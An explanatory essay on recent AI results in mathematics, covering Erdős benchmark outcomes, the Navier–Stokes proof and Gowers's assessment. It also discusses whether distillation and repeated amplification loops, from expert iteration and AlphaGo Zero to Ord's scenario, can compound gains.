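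Older models could apparently solve at least one of the ten problems. thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, used in their ordinary chat interfaces, have since proved that non-sofic groups exist. The models may therefore have had the ability before anyone asked them the right question. However, the person who asked them did so after OpenAI's announcement, already knowing that a solution existed and which way the answer went. A model given that information can look for a counterexample without also trying to prove that none exists.

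### A fixed list of 68 problems

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, avoids most of these uncertainties. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult that were still open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove a formal statement in Lean. It could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but had no internet access or human help.

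Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The table covers all of Astra's attempts on the five problems it solved.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
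| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The powers of 2 have this property, so {1, 2, 4, 8} works, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only about 0.22 times 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for large enough sets, the fraction can be as small as one likes.

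This result clearly meets the all-time yardstick. Nobody had solved the problem in 95 years, a program has checked the proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom gave the model no mathematical hints. Most of the problems on the list have received much attention in recent decades, so neglect probably doesn't explain all five results.

The benchmark also helps separate the effects of better training and longer thinking. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models failed on both with the same budget, even though Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so it could do roughly twice as much thinking for the same money. The newer model clearly made the difference on these two problems. But even Astra needed between 5 and 19 hours, so it could not have found and formalized the solutions in a quick reply.

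Problem 1 is better evidence for the value of a larger budget, since both successes cost more than $300. Problems 548 and 571 also cost more than that to solve, but the model solved each in only one of three attempts, so luck may have played a part. Between attempts, the researchers also changed how the model worked, and they have not yet measured how success grows with the budget.

Making more attempts often didn't produce a solution. Of the 63 problems that Astra never solved, 56 got two to five completed attempts each, for a total of 172 failed attempts.

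All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with $200 in OpenAI's announcement. The gap is partly because the $44,000 includes failures, repeated solutions of the same problem, and the work of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some failed attempts may therefore have found the right argument but run out of money while formalizing it. The benchmark run alone, with one attempt per problem, cost about $10,000 per solution.

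Other systematic tests have had similarly low success rates. The Decoder reports that when researchers tested Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, on 700 open problems, only 6.5% of its answers were usable. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a search program that tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5%. The three percentages can't be used to compare the systems' abilities, because Bloom's problems are much harder. But all three are low enough that a list of successes without the failures would give too favorable an impression.

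No model could have memorized solutions to Bloom's problems, because none existed. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. So Astra was probably not recalling a single forgotten argument, though each of its arguments could still combine known techniques.

### Ten thousand agents

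On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down after a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can break down in this way, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

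International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then set roughly 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. In 88 hours, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

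The 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is less than four days but adds up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. This conversion is crude, since many agents probably duplicated one another's work and an agent may do much more or less than a person in an hour. Even so, the effort may have been comparable to a whole research field's. A group of ordinary thinkers working that long might also solve problems that no individual could.

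After the earlier results, the statistician Nate Silver, whom thezvi quotes, similarly wondered what human mathematicians would achieve with the same resources and strong incentives. thezvi doubts that more money would help much in the short term, because good mathematicians are scarce and take years to train. A laboratory can copy a good model 10,000 times, which is an advantage over people even if no single copy thinks better than they do.

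The model was also new. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of it as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI used both a better model and far more inference compute, so the result can't show how much each contributed. A useful test would be to give Astra the same 130 billion tokens, or to give the new model only as many tokens as one agent used.

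People had already come close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumors that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to be about a version of the Euler equations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved that problem first. OpenAI says its agents found their own proof, but the rumors may have helped the company decide where to use its computing power.

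NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, another Fields medalist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper needed serious rewriting. The Clay Institute had not accepted the solution when OpenAI announced it.

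Maynard was one of 25 Fields medalists who signed a statement criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. He thought the episode could have been a model of collaboration but had become a messy battle. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group, which includes Hairer, to help review and share new results. The group has no say over how fast the company pursues those results.

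### Which problems suit the models?

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced the ten Astra results, Gowers (2026) looked for a pattern in these successes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He calls them extraordinarily impressive but doubts that models were better than all people at every part of mathematics. If they had been, he argues, their great advantage in speed would have led to many more results.

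Gowers noticed that nearly all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, such as the non-sofic group, rather than proofs that something is always true. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, similarly divides AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Gowers doesn't think models have a special talent for counterexamples, since proving a general theorem also involves finding things, such as a useful intermediate property. He suspects the pattern comes from the way models work.

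Models can draw on a lot of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. They should therefore do well when the best method is to try many ideas, none especially original, until one works. Gowers says experts are often amazed by an AI proof, then realize that a suitable specialist could have found it quite easily with the right small hint.

He thinks people may still be better at judging whether an approach is making progress, which he calls having a "nose" for it. When he discusses open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, its replies often include a claimed reduction of the problem to a narrower one. These claims sound promising at first, but less so after five of them have led to no obvious progress.

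Speed is a poor substitute for this kind of judgment. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices in a row, with ten plausible options each time, for a total of 10²⁰ possible paths. A computer that searches a million times faster than a person can search only six choices further in the same time. A mathematician who can tell which two options are worth trying at each point has only about a million paths to search.

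Gowers gives two reasons why models might be slow to learn to judge which approaches are promising. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models get few examples of how mathematicians chose a direction. A model that can search quickly also has less need to learn which directions to avoid. He suggests penalizing models during training for exploring too many dead ends, but thinks they may well learn this judgment within a year or two. He presents his view as an impression rather than a tested theory.

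The Erdős benchmark fits some parts of this account better than others. Astra's 172 unsuccessful attempts may reflect poor judgment or a lack of the right ideas, and the published results don't show which. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so those successes don't seem to depend on luck in individual attempts. Problem 548 is also an exception to the pattern of counterexamples, because Astra proved a general statement. That statement, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is that any network with enough connections contains every tree of a certain size.

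In October, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of which came from this release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

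Gowers's argument still fairly describes the models he was writing about, but the release makes it a weaker description of the newest ones. The release can't show how often the new model fails or what each success costs. The other 51 problems on Bloom's list were still open, and people had posed all the solved ones. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research, and their benchmark doesn't measure it.

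Gowers also proposed a stricter test of originality. An AI proof would convince him if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. That solution used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found new uses for it. The Navier–Stokes proof might contain such a method, but mathematicians would first have to understand the proof well enough to tell.

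## Can the gains of long reasoning be trained into a faster model?

GPT-6 Astra needed at least five hours for each of the Erdős problems it solved. If training could build the gains from such long reasoning into a model's weights, a later model might solve similar problems much faster. In this kind of training, which researchers call distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher. The teacher is a stronger or slower system, and can be the same model with more time to think.

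A student model can be faster than its teacher in three ways. It can be smaller and write the same long chain of thought with less compute per token, it can reach the answer with a shorter chain, or it can answer immediately. In the table, x is the question, z is the teacher's chain, z′ is a shorter chain, y is the answer, and p is the probability that the student assigns to the text.

| Goal | What training lowers, on average |
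|---|---|
| Same chain, smaller model | −log p(z and y, given x) |
| Shorter chain | −log p(z′ and y, given x) |
| No chain | −log p(y, given x) |

All three use the same prediction task as ordinary training. Their goals differ only in how much of the teacher's reasoning the student has to write.

### Copying the whole chain

DeepSeek transferred R1's reasoning to several smaller open models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples. It reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that the fine-tuned models outperformed the same models with ordinary instruction training.

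In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, short chains from R1-32B, one of the students, were nearly as accurate as R1's on easy problems but much less accurate on hard ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers selected problems according to the lengths of the chains.

Distillation can also widen the range of problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues tested a model distilled from R1 and concluded that it had learned ways of reasoning from R1 that its base model lacked.

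But a student can also copy a teacher's style without learning what the teacher knows. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) describes models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. However, more imitation data did not narrow the gap with ChatGPT any further, and the models got worse at factual questions. In one example, the student copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely inaccurate. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding examples.

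These findings are consistent with each other if a student model learns how to work through problems from its teacher but gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. That would also explain why 1,000 examples were enough to improve s1-32B.

Training a smaller model to copy the whole chain of reasoning reduces the compute needed per token but not the number of steps. R1-32B, which was trained this way, still scored highest on the AIME when it used about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

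### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. When it writes a step the teacher would not have written, it has to continue from a situation that was not in its training data, as *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher corrects it. At each token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity to be lowered as the average, over questions and attempts, of

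(1/N) · Σ D(Tᵢ, Sᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the attempt, Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token i, and D measures how far apart they are. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up T·log(T/S) over all possible next tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. A student that gives each 50% has a divergence of about 0.37. If training moves it to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

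This gives the student much more feedback than R1-Zero got from its rewards, because the teacher can correct every token of a failed attempt, as long as the teacher can still interpret what the student wrote.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student, so it doesn't need a larger model as the teacher. Both get the problem, but only the teacher gets a reference solution. This works if the model can follow a solution that it couldn't find on its own.

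The student's recurring errors can still persist, because each round of training uses the current student's attempts. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore samples attempts from a mixture of student and teacher. The mixture favors tokens to which both models assign high probability, so the attempts stay close to the student's writing but avoid some of its worst errors. On mathematics, this made Qwen3-4B-Base 6.91 points more accurate than ordinary on-policy distillation, with answers 41% shorter. At least some of the text in the longer answers was therefore unnecessary.

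### Turning long reasoning into quick replies

Many current models can either reason at length or reply directly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SeOPD*, used a model's thinking mode to train its non-thinking mode:

1. In thinking mode, the model writes a chain of thought about a question.
2. In non-thinking mode, it writes a reply without seeing that chain.
3. The thinking mode reads the question, the chain and the reply, and gives its own probabilities for each token of the reply.
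4. Training moves the non-thinking mode's probabilities toward these.

The method doesn't need an answer key or a stronger model. The quick reply can still be long and contain some working, so the method shortens the reasoning but doesn't necessarily remove it.

On science questions in four subjects, Qwen3-8B's average score without thinking rose from 47.5% to 60.6%. Its score on programming problems rose from 51.7% to 56.4%. The thinking mode, which uses the same weights, also improved, from 48.8% to 60.2% on science.

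At the start, the thinking mode was barely better than its student at science and worse at programming. Chen and colleagues argue that a reasoning chain can contain useful information even when its final answer is wrong. For the science questions, they measured how much the chain changed the probability of the correct answer. Quick replies improved in every case where the chains raised that probability on average. In biology, the chains of a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning lowered it on average, and the accuracy of the model's quick replies fell from 32.6% to 28.8%.

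The training may also have made the model more familiar with these kinds of questions, which would help it both with and without thinking. A better test of general speed is whether the gains carry over to another subject. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on programming, it got better at programming, but its score on 500 MATH problems without thinking hardly changed, from 83.8% to 84.2%. With thinking, the trained model scored 96.4%, about 12 points higher.

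The model learned something from its own longer reasoning, but it learned more from correct answers. A similar method that gave the teacher the correct answers averaged 73.9% on the science questions.

The researchers also had to penalize the thinking mode for moving away from the original model. Without this penalty, it gradually stopped writing chains of thought and answered directly, so the quick mode had no reasoning to learn from.

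A model can do some of its thinking before a question arrives, with no change to its weights. Snell calls this sleep-time compute. The model might study a document or a collection of code in advance, then use its notes to answer questions quickly. This helps most when many questions concern the same material and are easy to predict. On a set of software tasks, it helped when the model had little time to answer, but ordinary thinking did better when the model had more time.

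### Answering with no chain at all

Some early experiments trained models to answer without writing out any reasoning. In 2024, researchers had Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answer unlabeled questions using a slow method. They kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, then trained the same model to give those answers directly.

This training worked very well on some simple tasks. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the model got 30.0% right if it answered directly and 44.5% if it used the slower method of rephrasing the question first. After training on the filtered answers, it got 98.0% right without rephrasing. Training on unfiltered answers still brought it to 87.5%, nearly twice the score of the slow method that produced those answers. The filter therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain, most of which probably came from training on many examples of the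 same simple task. On a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, training raised the accuracy of direct answers from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the slow method's 77.2%.

The same approach failed on grade-school mathematics. The researchers had the model reason through 7,461 problems, took a majority vote among ten attempts at each, and trained on the final answers alone. Only 56.8% of those answers were correct, which probably hurt performance, but the model also had to learn how to get from each question to its answer without being shown the steps.

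Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the chain gradually instead. They first trained a model to write every step of a calculation. They then deleted the first few tokens of the chain from the training examples, trained the model until it could manage without them, and deleted a few more. If the full chain has m tokens and s of them are gone, training lowers

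−log p(remaining m − s tokens and y, given x).

Once all the reasoning tokens have been removed, the model answers directly. Sudden changes made the training unstable, so Deng and colleagues occasionally removed a few tokens ahead of schedule to prepare the model for the next stage.

After training with written steps, GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing the steps out. The full working takes about 246 tokens, and leaving it out made the model 11 times faster. When the same model was trained on answers alone, it got 29% right with four-digit numbers and none with nine-digit ones.

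The results on grade-school word problems were less impressive. The last column shows how much of the advantage of writing out a chain of reasoning remained after the chain was removed.

| Model | With a chain | Trained on answers alone | After gradual removal | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
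| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The reasoning chains for these word problems were only about 20 tokens long, while today's reasoning models write thousands. Deng and colleagues also used about 378,000 training examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether training could remove the need to write out a long argument in advanced mathematics.

A model can also get better at answering directly for reasons other than distillation. Deng and colleagues report that, without a chain, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the same word problems and GPT-4 solved 44%. OpenAI released both models before o1, so they could not have learned from its long reasoning. A larger network, more training data or greater familiarity with such problems could explain the improvement. GPT-4 still did better with a chain, solving 91%.

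### Chess without search

Chess offers a much larger test of whether training can replace thinking time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million games on Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 search each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates.

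The student estimates the value of each legal move and plays the best one, without exploring what might happen next. The largest student, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it could not simply have memorized them.

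The student was still much weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and the teacher 2711, a gap at which the weaker player should score less than 10%. The student's rating against people also partly reflects search. When it was winning easily, it sometimes played aimlessly because several moves looked equally good, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in those positions.

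Search still adds a lot to other networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, was rated 2418 using only its estimate of each position and 2858 when it also searched. AlphaZero gained a similar amount, from 1992 to 2470. But better network design can narrow the gap without search. Ruoss and colleagues note that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the Leela Chess Zero team, outperform their own at a similar size with less computation.

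Removing the search didn't necessarily make the program faster, either. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for computer chess tournaments, because a large network takes longer to evaluate a position than the small one inside Stockfish. Distillation saves time only if the student runs faster than the search or reasoning it replaces.

The student easily meets the equal-time yardstick against people. But its strength came from a superhuman teacher, and Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than the teacher. A model trained on human moves would have no superhuman teacher unless it could first improve its own play by thinking.

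### Why some reasoning resists compression

A long chain of reasoning can contain few steps that depend on earlier ones. For example, multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 products of single digits, none of which depends on another. A network can compute them all in parallel and then add them up, so a few layers can replace hundreds of written tokens.

Following a ball under shuffled cups takes more sequential steps as the number of swaps grows. Distillation changes a model's weights without adding layers, so long enough problems of this kind should still need intermediate steps, however good the training is. The theorems on serial computation don't establish the length at which a particular model will fail.

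A model can also fail to answer a problem directly even though it has enough layers to solve it. GPT-2 Small failed at four-digit multiplication when it trained on answers alone, but it learned to multiply nine-digit numbers directly when the chain of thought was gradually removed during training. With 11-digit numbers, it could drop only part of the chain, but it still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as with the full working. It may have needed the rest of the chain because of its limited depth, its small size or the training method.

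Adding layers may not help much if each layer becomes narrower. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests of small chess networks with the same number of parameters, those with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, those with 16 solved 81.3% and those with 32 solved 79.5%.

Another approach keeps the intermediate steps but doesn't write them out in words. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained one network to predict a teacher model's internal states as it reasoned, and a student model to use those predictions. The student could multiply four-digit numbers but mostly failed with five-digit ones. Newer methods let a model pass internal states, instead of written tokens, from one step to the next. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), a method called Coconut trains these hidden steps using only the final answer, while CODI trains them to match a written chain. SIM-CoT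 supervises each step separately, which makes training more stable. These methods can use fewer tokens, but the model still has to compute the hidden steps one after another. People also can't read hidden steps as they can a written chain.

Distillation works best when new problems resemble those the teacher has worked through. A later model could learn Astra's disproof of problem 1 and repeat it in seconds, but that wouldn't help it with a problem that needs a different idea. To solve a new problem quickly, it would have to learn which directions are worth trying, the sort of judgment Gowers thinks models still lack.

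Cheap models have nevertheless matched results that recently took enormous amounts of thinking. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's best score at a tiny fraction of the cost. Some of that saving may come from distillation, but better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, cheaper chips and training on similar puzzles could also have contributed. DeepSeek published its training method and the weights of the models it distilled from R1, so researchers can compare those models with their base models. But we can't tell from a closed model's price and score how much of its speed came from copying a slower model.

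## Do repeated rounds of reasoning and distillation compound?

In each round, developers use extra inference-time compute to improve the current model's answers (amplification), then train the next model to produce those answers with less reasoning (distillation). The next model could then spend its reasoning time on harder problems, and developers could repeat the process. If the rounds keep producing gains, a model that began by imitating people could far surpass them. But if each round gains less than the one before, the process levels off, perhaps almost immediately.

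### Learning from one's own search

Several researchers came up with this loop independently in 2017, according to Ord's essay on AI governance for Forethought. He credits DeepMind for AlphaGo Zero, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), who called their version expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*.

In expert iteration, the apprentice is a neural network that picks moves immediately, and the expert is a slow tree search. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert searches positions from those games for better moves. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices, then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as "a cycle of mutual improvement".

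Anthony and colleagues measured the steps separately in the board game Hex, on a nine-by-nine board. Their first expert was a search program that ran 10,000 simulated games per move and used no neural network. They trained a network on 100,000 of its moves, then on three more batches of the same size. The network won 87 of 162 games against the expert without using any search, so distillation had kept essentially all of the expert's strength.

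They then let the network guide the search. This new expert beat the old one in 97% of games, a gain of about 600 Elo points. Simply doubling the old expert's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%, a gain of about 40 points. If every further doubling also added 40 points, the old search would have needed more than 10,000 times as much computation to match the new one. Using the network made each simulation only about twice as slow.

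The network's strength also depended on what it imitated. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned how much of the search went to each possible move. The second was no better at predicting the chosen move, but it was about 50 points stronger because it learned which alternatives were nearly as good. After repeated rounds starting from scratch, the final player defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

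In Christiano's version, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into parts, copies of the current model help with the parts, and the next model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. This doesn't need a game to search, and it could apply to questions that no program can score. But without a score, a mistake the person misses can end up in the next model's training data.

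### How AlphaGo Zero improved

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games. Its network looks at a Go position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations then uses these outputs to work out better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides of a game with the help of this search and records the winner as z. As Silver and colleagues explain, training lowers

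(z − v)² − Σ π·log p + c·‖θ‖².

The first term trains the network to predict winners better. The second trains it to imitate the search, as in ordinary imitation learning. The third discourages large weights θ, and the constant c sets how strongly.

One round of search and training can make the next more productive. Suppose the network assigns a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move is strong and raises it to 60%. Training then moves the network's own estimate toward 60%. The next search will explore the move from the start and can use its simulations to examine the positions that follow.

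DeepMind (2017) describes the program as "its own teacher", but it had one source of outside information, the rules of Go. Under those rules, every game ends with a definite winner, so the program could discover that a position it had judged favorable was losing.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations previously unknown to people. It didn't always learn things in the order people do. For example, it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early, much later in its training. So the loop can discover new methods, which is hard to explain as pure imitation.

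DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play, and compared several programs at five seconds per move.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, a similar program that also used human data | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Ord puts the Elo ratings of the best human players in the low 3,000s. The network alone was therefore about as strong as a professional, although it chose its moves without looking ahead. But AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than people only when it also searched, which added 2,130 points.

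According to Ord, improvement stopped when the network could no longer get better at predicting the search's moves. Thinking time still greatly improved play, but training could no longer transfer that benefit to the network. The 2,130-point gap may overstate how much benefit was left to transfer, since the tournament allowed five seconds per move and searches in DeepMind's first training run took only about 0.4 seconds. Even so, the gap is so large that some of the search's strength probably came from calculations specific to each position, which a single pass through the network couldn't reproduce.

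### When gains add up and when they run out

A simple model shows what determines whether such a loop levels off. Suppose thinking time makes the first model g points better, and the next model keeps a share r of that gain. Suppose also that each later round adds s times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total improvement is

rg·(1 − sⁿ)/(1 − s).

If s is less than 1, the total approaches but never passes rg/(1 − s). If s is 1, each round adds the same amount, and if s is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The table uses made-up values of g = 100 and r = 0.8, so the first round always adds 80 points.

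| Rounds | Total when s = 0.7 | Total when s = 1 | Total when s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 222 | 400 | 488 |
| 10 | 259 | 800 | 1,275 |
| 20 | 266 | 1,600 | 4,582 |

With s = 0.7, the total never exceeds about 267 points, however many rounds there are. Perfect distillation in the first round (r = 1) would raise the limit only to 333, but increasing s to 0.9 instead would raise it to 800. The first round's result is the same in all three columns, so we can't tell from an impressive first round whether the process will continue.

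Anthony and colleagues likewise say that the speed of expert iteration depends on how far the expert outplays the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. Progress slows if either gets worse. AlphaGo Zero's progress apparently slowed because of the second.

The model tracks progress by round rather than by calendar time. If every round adds the same number of points but takes twice as long as the last, progress per day still slows.

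### Where language models get stuck

An early version of the loop for language models was STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a chain of thought for each question, and the researchers keep the chains that reach the known answer. For questions the model gets wrong, they reveal the answer and ask for a chain that leads to it, so the model can also learn from problems it never solves by itself. They then fine-tune the model on the chains they kept and repeat the process with the improved model.

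DeepSeek went through a similar cycle about twice when training R1, using reinforcement learning to improve the model. On the AIME, the first round added 15 points, retraining the base model kept all of that gain and added a little more, and the second round added only 1.7 points. In the simple model's terms, r was above 1 but s was only about 0.1. But one exam can't establish a general rate, and R1's later training also covered subjects that have little to do with mathematics.

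The training run that Yue and colleagues followed leveled off similarly. About four-fifths of the model's gain in one-attempt accuracy on new problems came in the first third of the run, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts fell. The model was losing some of the rare successes that later rounds would have needed as examples.

But its score on the training problems was still rising quickly at the end, so part of the trouble was that it kept practicing on the same ones. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because its opponent was always a copy of itself and improved along with it. For a language model, someone has to find or generate harder problems, as in curriculum reinforcement learning, and have a way to check the answers.

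An imperfect checker is least reliable on the hardest problems, and in a loop the wrong answers it accepts become training data. If a model answers only 5% of questions correctly and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, about two-thirds of the answers used to train the next model would be wrong. A loop can therefore work well on moderately difficult problems but fail on the hardest ones, which its developers most want to solve.

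Distillation can also damage a model's ability to think at length, which the next round depends on. This happened in Chen and colleagues' experiments until they added a penalty to prevent it. Their gains from training on programming barely carried over to mathematics, so a developer might have to run a separate loop for each subject.

The loop also needs training data. Yang shows in his thesis that a model can improve its basic abilities by generating synthetic text from a fixed amount of human text and then pretraining on the synthetic text, without copying a stronger model. This could reduce the need for new human writing, but one such improvement doesn't show that the improved model could repeat it with equal success.

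All this evidence comes from small or older models, including R1, which is nearly two years old. It shows how the loop can stall, but not how far the leading laboratories have taken it. Ord estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through more than 1,000 rounds, so the one or two rounds in most of these experiments are a very short test.

### Ord's case for a rapid climb

Ord argued in early 2025 that reasoning models had made a general version of AlphaGo Zero's loop more plausible. Pretraining gives a language model broad intuition, much as AlphaGo Zero's network provided intuition about good moves, and a long chain of thought takes the place of search. A developer could train a second model to give the reasoning model's final answers without the reasoning, then let the second model reason and repeat the process.

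Each round might take much less time than the months between major pretraining runs. In a later interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined a company producing a new model every hour. The company would pay for the thinking once, during training, and the final model could be very capable and cheap to use. Regulators might not learn about these models for some time, because many rules apply only when a company releases a model.

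Ord also describes using the same idea to produce training data. A reasoning model could write many proofs and programs, and developers could add the best ones to the data for the next pretraining run. For essays, where no program can check the result, the model could edit several drafts and keep those it rates highest for originality and insight. This might relieve a shortage of good training data without causing explosive growth.

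In the interview, he gave the literal loop less than a 50% chance of working and then suggested "maybe" 10%, although he thought there was a substantial chance that something like it would work. The loop might stall at the first step instead of the thousandth. Each new model might also need to be larger than the last to learn what the previous one had worked out, or the engineering might take years.

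His other main doubt is about subjects where success is hard to measure. A model can't learn to write persuasive letters to a regulator by sending 10,000 of them and seeing which ones work. Even where training succeeds, the skill may not carry over to other tasks. DeepMind's early Atari system used one training method for about 50 games, but it produced a separate player for each game, and none could play the other games.

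The main weakness in Ord's argument is the analogy with Go. AlphaGo Zero shows that gains can compound over many rounds, but it had exact rules, error-free scoring and unlimited practice games. Mathematics with a formal proof checker comes fairly close to those conditions, and software with good tests somewhat less so. His 10% estimate is an informal judgment about models from early 2025, so it is a weak guide to newer ones.

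### Feedback through AI research

Better models can also improve their successors by helping with AI research. For example, they might find a more efficient training algorithm instead of providing answers for the next model to copy. This loop is broader than repeated distillation, but it has a similar threshold.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses it as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

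R = χa/σ.

Here *a* measures how much an increase in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

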